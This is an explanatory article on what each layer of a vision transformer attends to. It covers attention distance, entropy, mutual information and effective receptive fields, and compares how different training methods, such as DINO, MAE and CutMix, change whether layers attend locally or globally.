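# What Each Layer of a Vision Transformer Attends To, and What This Suggests About Language Models

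## How a vision transformer processes an image

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of square patches, much as a language model processes text as a sequence of words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, replacing recurrent and convolutional networks with attention, a learned way of mixing information between positions. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied a nearly unmodified transformer to image patches. With enough training images, this model matched or beat the best convolutional networks of the day at image classification.

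A ViT passes its patches through a stack of layers. In each layer, every patch can draw information from every other patch. Training determines which ones it draws on, so researchers have to measure trained models to find out. Many of these measurements are of ViT-B/16, where B stands for Base, the model's size, and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels. It has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters (learned numbers). The Large model has 24 layers and the Huge model has 32.

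### From pixels to tokens

The programming tutorial *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022) runs a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels through ViT-B/16. The model first cuts the photograph into non-overlapping patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a learned matrix turns these into a vector of 768 numbers, called the patch token. The two counts match only by coincidence, since the Large model turns the same colour values into a vector of 1,024 numbers.

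Using patches instead of pixels as tokens reduces the computation that attention needs. Attention compares every token with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. With one token per pixel, a single attention map would need about 2.5 billion weights, compared with fewer than 40,000 for patches.

Attention by itself ignores the order of the patches, so shuffling them would reorder the output vectors without changing them. The model therefore adds a position embedding, a learned vector specific to one place in the grid, to each patch token. These vectors contain no information about the layout of the image when training starts, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that by the end, neighbouring places have similar vectors, as do places in the same row or column. They also trained a ViT-B/16 without position embeddings and fitted a simple classifier to its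 features with five images per class. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was 61.4%, compared with 64.2% with position embeddings. This drop is smaller than one might expect for a model that has no information about where each patch belongs in the image. More complex embeddings that encode rows and columns separately, or relative distances, did no better than the plain ones.

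A CLS token (short for "classification") then joins the sequence of patch tokens. It doesn't correspond to any part of the image and starts as the same learned vector for every image. It gathers information from the patches as it passes through the layers, and a small classifier turns its final vector into a label. "An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" reports that averaging the final patch tokens works equally well once the learning rate is adjusted, so the CLS token is more a convention inherited from language models than a necessity.

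The sequence now has 197 tokens, and its length and width stay the same through all 12 layers. A researcher can therefore trace any patch token, at any layer, back to the square of the photograph it started from.

### Attention, with numbers

Each layer of ViT-B/16 has 12 attention heads, which run in parallel with separate learned matrices. A head multiplies each token's vector by three of these matrices and obtains three shorter vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much the first takes from the second. The value is what it takes. For all tokens at once, Vaswani and colleagues write this as

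Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query (64 here). The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum over the row, so that the weights in a row are positive and add up to one. The division by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. If the numbers in a query and a key vary independently with variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and with large scores the softmax gives almost everything to one token and leaves training with very small gradients to learn from.

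Suppose an image has only four patches, in a two-by-two square, and no CLS token. The head's queries and keys each have four numbers, so √d = 2, and the top-left patch has the query (2, 1, 0, 1). Its row of attention is calculated as follows.

| Patch | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.644 |
| Top right | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.237 |
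| Bottom left | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.087 |
| Bottom right | (−1, 1, 0, −1) | −2 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.032 |

The top-left patch takes nearly two thirds of its new information from itself and about a quarter from its right-hand neighbour. If the four values, in the order of the table, are (10, 0), (0, 10), (10, 10) and (0, 0), the head's output for this patch is their weighted sum, (7.31, 3.24). No weight is ever exactly zero. The weights also have to add up to one, so a head cannot take in nothing by giving every patch a low weight.

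The four weights are the attention map of the top-left patch in this head. In ViT-B/16, each map has 197 weights, each head produces 197 maps, and there are 144 heads, for a total of about 5.6 million weights per photograph. Published pictures usually show only the CLS token's map or an average over many images.

An attention map shows only where a head reads, because the attention weights don't depend on the values. Replacing the four values in the example with others would change the output but not the map. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that, in transformers, which tokens a head reads from is separable from what it reads there and how it writes the result.

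### The feed-forward step and the residual stream

After attention, each layer applies a feed-forward step to each token separately. This step expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, passes them through a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768. It uses the same matrices for every token and moves no information between patches. Attention maps therefore don't show this step, although it holds about two thirds of a layer's weights (4.7 million, against 2.4 million for attention).

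Neither step replaces the token's vector. If x is the vector that enters a layer, the layer computes

x′ = x + attention(x), and then x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

with a rescaling of the numbers, called layer normalisation, before each step. Every token thus has a running vector to which each layer adds its output. Elhage and colleagues call it the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added, and what one layer writes stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Their work concerns small language models, but the equations of the ViT contain the same additions.

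*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared the size of the vector that a shortcut carries past a layer with the size of what the layer adds to it. The carried vector was larger relative to the addition in a ViT than in a ResNet, a convolutional network with similar shortcuts. In the first half of the ViT, the CLS token went through mostly unchanged while the patch tokens took in large additions. In the second half, the patch tokens were mostly unchanged and the CLS token took in the large additions. Training ViTs without the shortcuts in one of the middle layers lowered performance by 4%, and the features before and after that layer no longer resembled each other.

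By layer 9, a patch token has taken in information from other patches in each of the eight earlier layers. When an attention map shows a head in layer 9 giving a high weight to the patch with the toucan's beak, the head is reading whatever the residual stream holds at that position, which may not be about the beak.

*ViT-5* (2026), an update of the plain ViT, keeps much of the 2020 design, including the 12 layers, 12 heads and width of 768 for the Base size. It adds four register tokens, which are extra tokens that, like the CLS token, don't correspond to any part of the image. It also encodes position partly by rotating queries and keys. Most of the remaining changes listed in *RTLViT* (2026), a paper on reconstructing pictures from lensless cameras, are details of normalisation.

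### The contrast with convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so only a small region can influence each unit in the first layer. This region is the unit's receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives its width for any stack of layers. In the simplest case, where filters move one pixel at a time, the width is the sum of (filter width − 1) over all layers, plus 1. With filters three pixels wide, the receptive fields in the first three layers are 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide, and the network would need 112 layers to span a photograph 224 pixels wide. Real networks need fewer layers because some of them move the filter in larger steps. The final receptive field is 212 pixels wide in VGG-16 and 483 in ResNet-50, two widely used networks. Pixels near the centre of the receptive field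 have more influence because they are connected to the unit by more paths.

The first layer of a ViT can already connect opposite corners of the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads in the lowest layers attend to most of the image, while others attend to nearby patches. Unlike a convolutional network, which is designed to combine neighbouring pixels, a ViT has to learn from a large number of images that neighbouring patches belong together. The Large model with 16-pixel patches reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet after training on ImageNet's own 1.3 million images, slightly less than the smaller Base model. After training on 303 million images from a Google collection, it reached 87.1%, well ahead of the Base model.

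### How the models learn

Since the architecture fixes so little, two ViTs of the same size can have quite different attention patterns if they were trained on different tasks. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared six training methods on ViT-B/16, and the same six appear in most other studies.

- Supervised labels: the model learns to predict the category that people have assigned to each image.
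- CLIP: an image model and a text model learn together to match images with their captions, 400 million pairs in the original version. Studies of attention use only the image half.
- MoCo: the model sees altered versions of many images (cropped, recoloured, blurred) and learns to tell which of them come from the same original. It needs no labels.
- DINO: a "student" network learns to give the same output for one crop of an image as a "teacher" gives for another, where the teacher is a running average of earlier students. Its successors add a task at the level of patches, in which the student predicts the teacher's features for patches hidden from it. The latest, which Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DINOv3*, has 6.7 billion parameters in 40 layers. It also has a late training phase that holds the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model,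 because they had deteriorated over long training.
- MAE: the model sees a quarter of the patches and learns to reconstruct the pixels of the rest. A separate network, the decoder, does the final drawing, and the developers discard it after training.
- BEiT: masking hides about 40% of the image, and the model predicts a code from a fixed vocabulary for each hidden patch. There is no separate decoder, so the last layers of the ViT itself have to do that job.

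MAE and BEiT are both masked reconstruction methods. Neither gives the CLS token its own training task, so that token's attention is harder to compare with CLS attention in the other models.

### Three questions about a layer

A ViT layer can be described by how far it attends, which patches it attends to, and what its features encode. The usual measure of how far is attention distance, the average distance in the image to the attended patches, weighted by attention. Two heads with the same attention distance can attend to entirely different patches. The features are the content of the residual stream after the layer, which depends on the values, the feed-forward step and all the layers below as well as on the attention map. Short accounts of ViTs tend to mix up these properties. They call early layers "local" and late layers "global", then conclude that early layers encode edges and late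 layers encode objects.

In the late layers of supervised ViTs, attention maps can be a poor guide to what the features encode. Walmer and colleagues found that all heads in the last layers of both their supervised model and DINO attend across the image. DINO's heads tend to focus on the main object in the photograph, while the supervised model's heads attend mostly to a few scattered positions, in patterns that recur across heads and layers and have no evident spatial meaning. Yet when the researchers clustered 5,000 photographs from 50 categories by their CLS vectors, the supervised model's clusters matched the true categories increasingly well with depth, and in the end better than DINO's did. The researchers guess that these layers have finished processing the layout of the scene and are working towards the final decision.

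## How far each layer looks

Attention distance is the average distance from a patch to the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. The top-left patch of the four-patch image above, for example, gives 0.644 of its attention to itself (distance 0), 0.237 and 0.087 to the patches beside and below it (distance 1), and 0.032 to the opposite corner (distance √2). Its attention distance is 0.237 + 0.087 + 0.032 × 1.41 = 0.37 patch widths, or about 6 pixels if the patches are 16 pixels wide. Averaging this over all the patches of an image, and then over many images, gives a single number for the head.

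### Distance and entropy

The CLS token has no place in the image, so there is no distance to it. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, write out the usual remedy. They drop the CLS token from the attention map and divide each patch's remaining weights by their sum, so that the weights add up to one again:

Ãᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ / Σₖ Aᵢₖ

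Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight that patch i gives to patch j, and k runs over the patches only. For a square grid with G patches on each side and N = G² patches in total, the head's attention distance on one image is then

D = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ Ãᵢⱼ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ / (√2 (G − 1))

where pᵢ is the row and column of patch i. The divisor is the distance between opposite corners of the grid, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Many studies skip this last division and give the distance in pixels.

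Dividing the weights by their sum can change the result greatly. Gosthipaty and Paul's published code removes the CLS token but leaves the other weights as they are. Suppose that every patch in a ViT-B/16 head gives 70% of its attention to the CLS token and spreads the rest evenly over the image. This code would return about 35 pixels, which makes the head look local, whereas the renormalised distance is about 116 pixels. But the renormalised distance describes only 30% of the head's attention, which a reader can't tell from the number alone. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) address this in *Growing to See* by separately reporting the share of attention that patches give to the CLS token.

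Attention entropy measures how evenly a head spreads its attention, wherever the attended patches are:

H = −(1/(N ln N)) Σᵢ Σⱼ Ãᵢⱼ ln Ãᵢⱼ

A head's entropy is 0 if each patch attends to a single patch and 1 if each patch attends evenly to all of them. The top-left patch in the example has an entropy of 0.68. If each patch attends evenly to Nᴴ of the N patches in the grid, the head's entropy is H, so on a grid of 64 patches an entropy of 0.5 corresponds to attending evenly to 8 patches.

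Neither number is enough by itself. The following table gives both for some invented heads on an 8×8 grid.

| What every patch attends to | Distance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Only itself | 0 | 0 |
| Itself and the patches that touch it, evenly | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| The same patch near the centre of the image | 0.31 | 0 |
| One patch, four columns across and one row up or down | 0.42 | 0 |
| All 64 patches, evenly | 0.42 | 1 |
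| The corner farthest from it | 0.79 | 0 |

A head that attends to one distant patch can have the same attention distance as a head that attends evenly to the whole image, so entropy is needed to tell them apart. But entropy doesn't measure how far away the attended patches are, since it is 0 both when every patch attends only to itself and when every patch attends only to the far corner.

Some heads are hard to tell apart even with both entropy and distance. A head in which every patch attends only to the patch three columns away has an entropy of 0 and a distance of 0.30, almost the same as a head in which all patches attend only to one shared patch near the centre. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues therefore add a third measure, the normalised mutual information between the attending patch and the attended one, which measures how much knowing the first helps predict the second. It is 0 if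 all patches share the same attention map, as in the second head, and 1 if each patch attends exclusively to a different patch. The first head scores close to 1.

### What even attention scores

The value of 0.42 for even attention is a useful baseline for reading published distances. Two patches picked at random from an 8×8 grid are in the same row with probability 8/64 and d rows apart with probability 2(8 − d)/64, and likewise for columns. Averaging √(rows² + columns²) over all combinations gives 4.14 patch widths. The grid's diagonal is 7√2 = 9.90 patch widths, so the average distance is 4.14 / 9.90 = 0.418 of the diagonal.

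A head with a normalised distance of about 0.42 may therefore just be averaging the whole image, without favouring distant patches. The highest score any head can reach on this grid is only 0.79, because only the four corner patches have another patch a full diagonal away.

The baseline also depends on the patch's position. With even attention, the attention distance is 0.55 of the diagonal for a corner patch and 0.31 for a patch next to the centre. The average over all patches in the 14×14 grid of ViT-B/16 is 7.3 patch widths, which is 0.40 of the diagonal or about 116 pixels. A head that attends evenly to an entire image 224 pixels wide therefore has an attention distance of about half the image's width.

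An untrained head should also score close to the baseline, because its position embeddings don't yet encode which patches are neighbours. A head therefore starts with a long attention distance and has to learn a shorter one.

Measured heads cover most of the range between these cases. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained small ViTs with 8 layers of 8 heads on photographs cut into an 8×8 grid, and computed both measures over 5,000 test images. In one model, a head in the first layer had a distance of 0.008 and an entropy of 0.047, equivalent to attending to about 1.2 patches, nearly always the patch itself. The most diffuse of the 64 heads had an entropy of 0.975, equivalent to even attention over 58 of the 64 patches. The longest distance of any head was 0.482, only slightly above the score for even attention, and much of the attention that would be called "global" in this model is nearly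 uniform averaging.

### The first measurements

Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced attention distance in 2020 to find out whether even the first layers of a ViT use their ability to connect distant patches. They ran 128 images, each 224 pixels wide, through a model with 16 heads per layer and plotted each head's mean distance in every layer. In the lowest layers, some heads attended locally while others attended to most of the image. Distance increased with depth for all heads, and in the second half of the network most heads attended widely.

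Raghu and colleagues repeated the measurement a year later on larger samples. Their models had trained on JFT-300M, the large Google collection, and they averaged each head's distance over 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The two lowest layers again contained both local and global heads, while all heads in the two highest layers were global. This held for both ViT-B/32 and the much larger ViT-H/14. The larger models did not develop local heads in their lowest layers when trained on ImageNet alone.

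These results are the main source of the common statement that ViTs go from local to global, but they support a narrower version of it, in which local heads disappear with depth and global heads are present from the start. Both studies found a mix of local and global heads in the lowest layers, so it is wrong to call an early layer as a whole local. A layer's average distance can hide this mix. If half of the heads had a distance of 20 pixels and the other half 110, the average would be 65, which is far from the distance of any head.

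The main plot by Raghu and colleagues also leaves out the middle of the network, showing only the two lowest and two highest layers (4 of 32 for ViT-H/14). Their conclusion that attention is global in the higher layers is based on the last two. Dosovitskiy and colleagues plotted all layers and found that the average attention distance rose throughout, as did Gosthipaty and Paul for the 12 layers of a ViT-B/16. Other training methods can give a different curve. In a 24-layer model that Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained with the DINOv3 method, the average distance was shortest at around layer 11, which a plot of only the lowest and highest layers would not show.

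Both early studies report distances without entropies, so they cannot distinguish the two kinds of global head in the table above. Uniform attention gives a distance of about 116 pixels whether patches are 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide. The distance axes in Raghu and colleagues' plots for ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14 go up to about 120 pixels, so the most global heads can't have a distance far above that of uniform attention. This is consistent with heads that average over the image, but heads that pick out particular patches at various distances could produce the same figure.

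Local heads in a plain ViT may do a similar job to the early layers of a convolutional network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest this because they found that highly local attention was less pronounced in hybrid models, where a ResNet processes the image before the transformer receives it. An experiment by Raghu and colleagues also supports this idea. They grouped heads from the first layer of a ViT, from the most local to the most global, and compared each group's output with the features in the lower layers of a ResNet. They used centred kernel alignment, which is high when the same images are similar, and the same images different, under both sets of features. The most local heads were the most similar to the ResNet, and the similarity fell steadily as the group's attention distance increased. So, at least in the first layer, heads that attend over different distances also produce different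 features.

### Effective receptive fields

Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe attention distance as analogous to receptive field size in a convolutional network. The analogy is loose, because a receptive field accumulates over layers, while attention distance is measured within one layer. A late-layer head that attends only to an adjacent patch has a short attention distance, even though that patch's token already holds information from elsewhere in the image.

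The effective receptive field does accumulate across layers. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li et al., 2017) introduced this measure before ViTs existed. It includes only the pixels in a unit's ordinary receptive field that have more than a negligible influence on the unit. Influence is the gradient of the unit with respect to the pixel, or how much the unit's value changes when the pixel changes by a tiny amount.

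To measure how far a layer looks, researchers run an image through the network, choose the unit at the centre of the layer, set the gradient to 1 there and to 0 at all other positions in the layer, and propagate it back to the pixels with the same algorithm used in training. This takes a single backward pass per image and produces a map with one value per pixel. Because the map depends on the image, researchers average the maps over many images.

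In a convolutional network, the map has the shape of a bell curve, because of the greater number of paths from central pixels. With filters three pixels wide, the numbers of paths from neighbouring pixels in one row are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 after two layers and 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 after three, and the counts approach a normal distribution as layers are added. For n layers with equal weights in filters of width k, and no nonlinear steps in between, Luo and colleagues derive its standard deviation:

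σ = √(n(k² − 1) / 12)

The effective receptive field therefore grows with the square root of depth, while the ordinary one grows in proportion to depth. The 112-layer network in the earlier example has an ordinary receptive field that spans a whole photograph. For its effective receptive field, the formula gives a standard deviation of 8.6 pixels, so about 95% of the influence along a row comes from within 17 pixels of the centre.

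The gap between the ordinary and effective receptive fields is smaller in real networks, but still large. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label the parts of street scenes. Its top units had an ordinary receptive field 505 pixels wide, but their effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 after. The ResNet's shortcut connections make the effective field smaller.

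Raghu and colleagues applied the method to ViTs and ResNets, taking the absolute value of the gradient at the centre of each layer and averaging over 32 images. The ResNet's fields were small and grew gradually from layer to layer. The ViT's fields were larger in the lower layers and became much more global about midway through the network. The fields were compared visually, without measuring their width at each layer, so the comparison is better evidence for the order of these changes than for the size of the difference.

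Even in the ViT's late layers, where all the measured heads are global, the central patch influences its own token far more than any other patch does. This is because the shortcuts carry the token's earlier content past every layer. When Raghu and colleagues computed the receptive field of the attention step's output before it was added to the residual stream, the central patch no longer dominated in the later layers. So late attention steps in a ViT do gather information from across the image. In the ResNet, by contrast, the receptive fields before and after the addition looked much the same.

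Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields*, looked at the end of the network with a slightly different procedure:

1. They average the numbers in the final vector of the central patch.
2. They compute the gradient of this average with respect to every pixel and average it over the three colours.
3. They set negative values to zero, so that these cannot cancel positive ones from other images.
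4. They average the resulting maps over a large set of images.

The maps for several sizes of ViT again showed mostly the central patch, with a weak contribution from the rest of the image, where near patches counted for more than distant ones. ViT-L/16 had a wider field than ViT-B/16 after training, but untrained models of the two sizes had the same field, so the difference comes at least partly from what the larger model learns.

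The preference for near patches depends on the position embeddings. When Kim and colleagues replaced these embeddings in a trained model with random numbers and changed nothing else, near patches no longer contributed more than distant ones.

The same researchers also examined a variant of ViT-B/16 that encodes position in every layer by adding a learned number to the attention score for each possible offset between two patches. These numbers show how strongly each layer favours nearby patches based on position alone. The researchers averaged them over the heads in each layer and fitted a two-dimensional bell curve to the result. The curve accounted for between 81% and 91% of the variation in nine of the first ten layers, and for 57% in layer 2. Across these ten layers, its standard deviation was between 4 and 7 patch widths and did not increase steadily with depth. In layers 11 and 12, the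 curve accounted for about 1% of the variation or less, and the numbers showed no pattern.

This agrees with the purely global heads that Raghu and colleagues found in the last two layers of their models, but it comes from the learned weights instead of attention maps. However, it covers only one of the two terms in the attention score. The other term, the match between queries and keys, can still make a head in layer 12 attend to nearby patches, depending on their content. An average over 12 heads could also hide a few that still favour nearby patches.

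## How training changes the order of local and global layers

The clearest evidence that attention goes from local to global comes from models trained on about 300 million labelled photographs. Models trained on other data or tasks can have a different order. Some have no local heads near the input, and others have local heads even in their last layers.

### Less training data

Raghu and colleagues also trained ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 on ImageNet alone, which has 1.3 million photographs. The heads in the lowest layers of these models did not learn to attend locally. The models were also much less accurate. Linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a layer's frozen features) were about 30 percentage points less accurate than with the larger dataset, even for layers in the middle of the network.

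They suggest that early local attention is important for good performance. The smaller ViT-B/32 fits this idea, since it learned local heads from ImageNet alone and was about as accurate as when it had trained on the larger dataset. However, this is a correlation across three models. A large model with too little data could fail to learn local heads and also classify poorly, without the first causing the second. ViT-B/32 also differs from ViT-L/16 in more than size, because it cuts the image into only 49 patches instead of 196.

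The lower layers may need far fewer than the full 300 million images. Raghu and colleagues trained ViT-L/16 and ViT-B/32 on subsets of the large dataset and compared their features with those of models trained on all of it. With 3% of the images (about 9 million), the lower layers' features were already very similar, while the higher layers needed more data. The comparison didn't include attention distances, so it is only indirect evidence about local heads.

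Supervised training on ImageNet alone can also produce the usual order. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling*, Xie, Geng and colleagues (2022) measured attention in DeiT, a ViT-B trained on ImageNet's labels with heavy augmentation (random changes to the training images). Its heads attended more locally in the lower layers and more globally in the higher ones.

### Six training methods compared

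Walmer and colleagues measured attention distance in all 12 layers of ViT-B/16 for the six training methods described earlier. In every model, the first layers had many global heads, and the average distance then fell to a low point around layers 3 to 6. The average rose again in the supervised, CLIP, DINO and MoCo models, whose last layers had only global heads, but stayed lower in MAE and BEiT, whose later layers had heads ranging from local to global. They repeated the measurement on 20 models of various sizes, with patches from 8 to 32 pixels wide, and found that the way attention distance changed across layers depended mainly on the training method.

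Walmer and colleagues note that the early dip contrasts with Raghu and colleagues' results. The two are partly compatible, because Raghu and colleagues' plot left out the middle layers, where the dip would appear, and did show global heads in the lowest layers. The conflict with Dosovitskiy and colleagues is harder to explain, since they plotted every layer and found that distance increased with depth. Differences in training may be responsible, because Walmer and colleagues' supervised model had been trained on a larger version of ImageNet and then on the standard one, but neither study isolated the cause.

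Xie and colleagues compared DeiT with MoCo and with SimMIM, another masked reconstruction method. In SimMIM, the ViT receives placeholder tokens for the hidden patches, and a single linear layer turns its output into pixels. The ViT's own last layers therefore have to do most of the reconstruction, as in BEiT. Every layer of SimMIM had both local and global heads, and the average attention distance fell slightly with depth. MoCo behaved much like DeiT, and Xie and colleagues describe attention in both as moving from local to global with depth. Walmer and colleagues' curve for MoCo has the additional early dip, but the two studies agree above the first few layers.

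Masked reconstruction probably encourages local attention because nearby pixels tend to be similar, which makes them useful for filling in a hidden patch. How local the attention becomes also depends on the masks. Xie and colleagues varied the size and number of hidden patches for SimMIM on a Swin transformer, a variant that restricts attention to windows. Attention distance was short when hidden pixels were on average 10 to 20 pixels from the nearest visible one. These models also reached the highest accuracy after fine-tuning (further training of the whole network on a labelled task).

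### Heads that become alike

The heads in a layer could all be global and still attend to very different places. To test this, Xie and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attention maps of different heads in the same layer. The divergence is zero if two maps are identical and grows as they differ more. In DeiT and MoCo, the divergence fell with depth and was close to zero in the last three layers, while in SimMIM it remained large in every layer.

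The researchers suspected that such similar heads waste capacity. They removed the last layers of a supervised Swin transformer before fine-tuning it on two tasks. With two to eight layers removed, it was better than the full network at estimating body poses and about as good at estimating depth. A model trained by masked reconstruction did not benefit from removing layers. However, the last layers of a supervised classifier may be a poor starting point for pose estimation because they are specialised for ImageNet's categories, whether or not their heads are alike.

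Training can also be designed to keep late heads different. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, trained a ViT-L/16 with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and averaged the CLS token's attention maps in the last layer over many photographs. Most heads concentrated on the centre. The researchers then added two training tasks, each using a random box in the image:

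- For the inside of the box, the student sees the whole image but uses only the last-layer heads that attend most to the box. Its output has to match the teacher's output for a crop of the box.
- For the outside, the student uses the heads that attend most to the rest of the image, and the teacher sees the image with the box masked out.

With both tasks, different heads attended to different parts of the image. Their average map also matched object outlines better (67.3% overlap, up from 63.7%), although classification accuracy fell slightly. The similarity of late heads in DINOv2 therefore comes partly from its training tasks. These measurements cover only the CLS token's attention, so they don't show whether the patches' attention changed in the same way.

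### Query–key mutual information

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, compared the attention maps of two patches in different parts of the same photograph. In the late layers of MoCo, the maps were almost identical, both showing the shape of the main object. Maps from global heads need not match, because each patch could attend to a different set of distant patches. In SimMIM, each patch attended mostly to its own surroundings and to similar patches.

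Park and colleagues measured this with the normalised mutual information described earlier, in which the attending patch is the query and the attended patch is the key. Let Ãᵢ be the attention map of patch i over the N patches, and let p be the average of all N maps, which gives the share of attention that each patch receives. Write S for the ordinary entropy of a set of weights, −Σ w ln w. If each patch counts equally as a query, then

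NMI = (S(p) − (1/N) Σᵢ S(Ãᵢ)) / √(ln N · S(p))

The first term in the numerator is the uncertainty about which patch receives attention when the attending patch is unknown. The second is the average uncertainty that remains once the attending patch is known. Their difference is the mutual information, which the denominator scales to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose each patch in an 8×8 grid attends evenly to the four patches in its own 2×2 block. Every patch receives the same total attention, so S(p) = ln 64. Each individual map has entropy ln 4, so the result is (ln 64 − ln 4) / ln 64 = 0.67. The table below gives the values for this and some other invented heads, along with their attention distances as fractions of the grid's diagonal.

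| What every patch attends to | Distance | NMI |
|---|---|---|
| Only itself | 0 | 1 |
| Its own 2×2 block, evenly | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Its own half of the image (left or right), evenly | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| The patch at its mirror position, left to right | 0.40 | 1 |
| All 64 patches, evenly | 0.42 | 0 |

The last two heads have nearly the same attention distance, but one has high mutual information and the other has low. High mutual information therefore means that attention depends on the attending patch, not that it is local.

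In the late layers, MoCo's mutual information was much lower than SimMIM's. Park and colleagues found the same contrast between three methods that compare whole images (MoCo, a variant of SimCLR, and DINO) and three masked reconstruction methods (SimMIM, BEiT and MAE). The difference between MoCo and SimMIM also appeared in Tiny, Small and Base models. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically: MAE learns diverse attention patterns, while contrastive learning, which includes MoCo, collapses to global ones.

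MoCo's third layer is an exception because its attention is local and depends on the attending patch. A few of its heads have a mutual information close to 1, which raises the layer's average to about SimMIM's level or above. The layer also falls within the dip that Walmer and colleagues found in layers 3 to 6.

Several of Park and colleagues' experiments suggest that late attention depends on what the last layers have to produce:

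- They trained a model on both tasks at once, with a weight of 20% on MoCo's and 80% on SimMIM's. Attention depended on the attending patch in the early layers but much less in the last ones.
- When they fine-tuned SimMIM on image labels, the mutual information in its late layers fell significantly, so the same network changed its late attention when it had to classify whole images.
- In MAE, which has a separate decoder, the late layers of the ViT had lower mutual information than those of SimMIM, while the decoder's layers had higher values.

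Training on a task about individual patches thus seems to keep attention specific to each patch in the layers that carry out the task, while training on a task about the whole image makes the patches' attention maps more alike.

Whether local or global attention is better depends on how the model is used. When Park and colleagues restricted MoCo's attention to progressively smaller neighbourhoods around each patch, linear-probe accuracy fell but accuracy after fine-tuning rose.

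### The CutMix experiment

Training can also change the early layers without changing the task or the amount of data. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained their small ViTs on CIFAR-100. This dataset has 50,000 training photographs, each 32 pixels wide, in 100 categories. The basic recipe altered the images only by random cropping and horizontal flipping. The researchers then tested every combination of three additional techniques:

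- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. They applied it to 60% of the training batches.
- AutoAugment changes the shape and colours of images according to a set of rules found by an automatic search.
- Label smoothing moves a small part of the target probability, here 5%, from the correct category to all categories evenly.

All eight models had the same architecture and optimiser settings. The table gives the shortest and longest attention distances among each model's 64 heads, again as a fraction of the diagonal.

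| CutMix | AutoAugment | Label smoothing | Shortest distance | Longest distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.008 | 0.482 | 63.4% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.009 | 0.481 | 60.3% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.024 | 0.492 | 55.1% |
| Yes | No | No | 0.021 | 0.427 | 55.1% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.210 | 0.449 | 55.6% |
| No | Yes | No | 0.254 | 0.436 | 55.2% |
| No | No | Yes | 0.315 | 0.463 | 49.2% |
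| No | No | No | 0.316 | 0.588 | 48.5% |

All four models trained with CutMix had at least one head with a distance of 0.024 or less, while no head in the models trained without it had a distance below 0.210. The order of the layers also changed. With all three techniques, the first layer was the most local and distance tended to increase with depth, but without any of them there was no clear difference between early and late layers. The architecture and training photographs were the same, so whether the layers went from local to global depended on the training recipe.

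Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest that CutMix makes the model classify each image from part of it. Early layers then have to find useful information in small neighbourhoods, because a distant patch may come from another photograph. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Training also stopped when validation accuracy had not improved for 20 epochs (passes through the training images), so the models may have trained for different lengths of time. If CutMix delayed that point, longer training could explain part of the effect.

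The researchers conclude that AutoAugment and label smoothing have no independent effect on locality. But the shortest distance fell from 0.316 to 0.254 with AutoAugment alone, and to 0.210 when they added label smoothing. They trained each model with only one random seed, so it's unclear whether these differences are real. The difference between models with and without CutMix is much larger and appears in all four pairs of models.

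This result may not generalise to other datasets or larger models, however. The networks had 2.4 million parameters, about 3% as many as ViT-B/16, and the researchers tested all eight combinations only on CIFAR-100. On two other datasets, they compared the basic and full recipes. The shortest distance fell from 0.317 to 0.199 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.301 to 0.244 on Tiny-ImageNet, where random colour changes replaced AutoAugment. Both full recipes included CutMix, but neither produced a head nearly as local as those in the CIFAR-100 models trained with CutMix. The CIFAR-10 value is only slightly below the 0.210 that one CIFAR-100 model reached without CutMix, and the Tiny-ImageNet value is above it. CutMix therefore does not guarantee very local heads, even in networks of this size.

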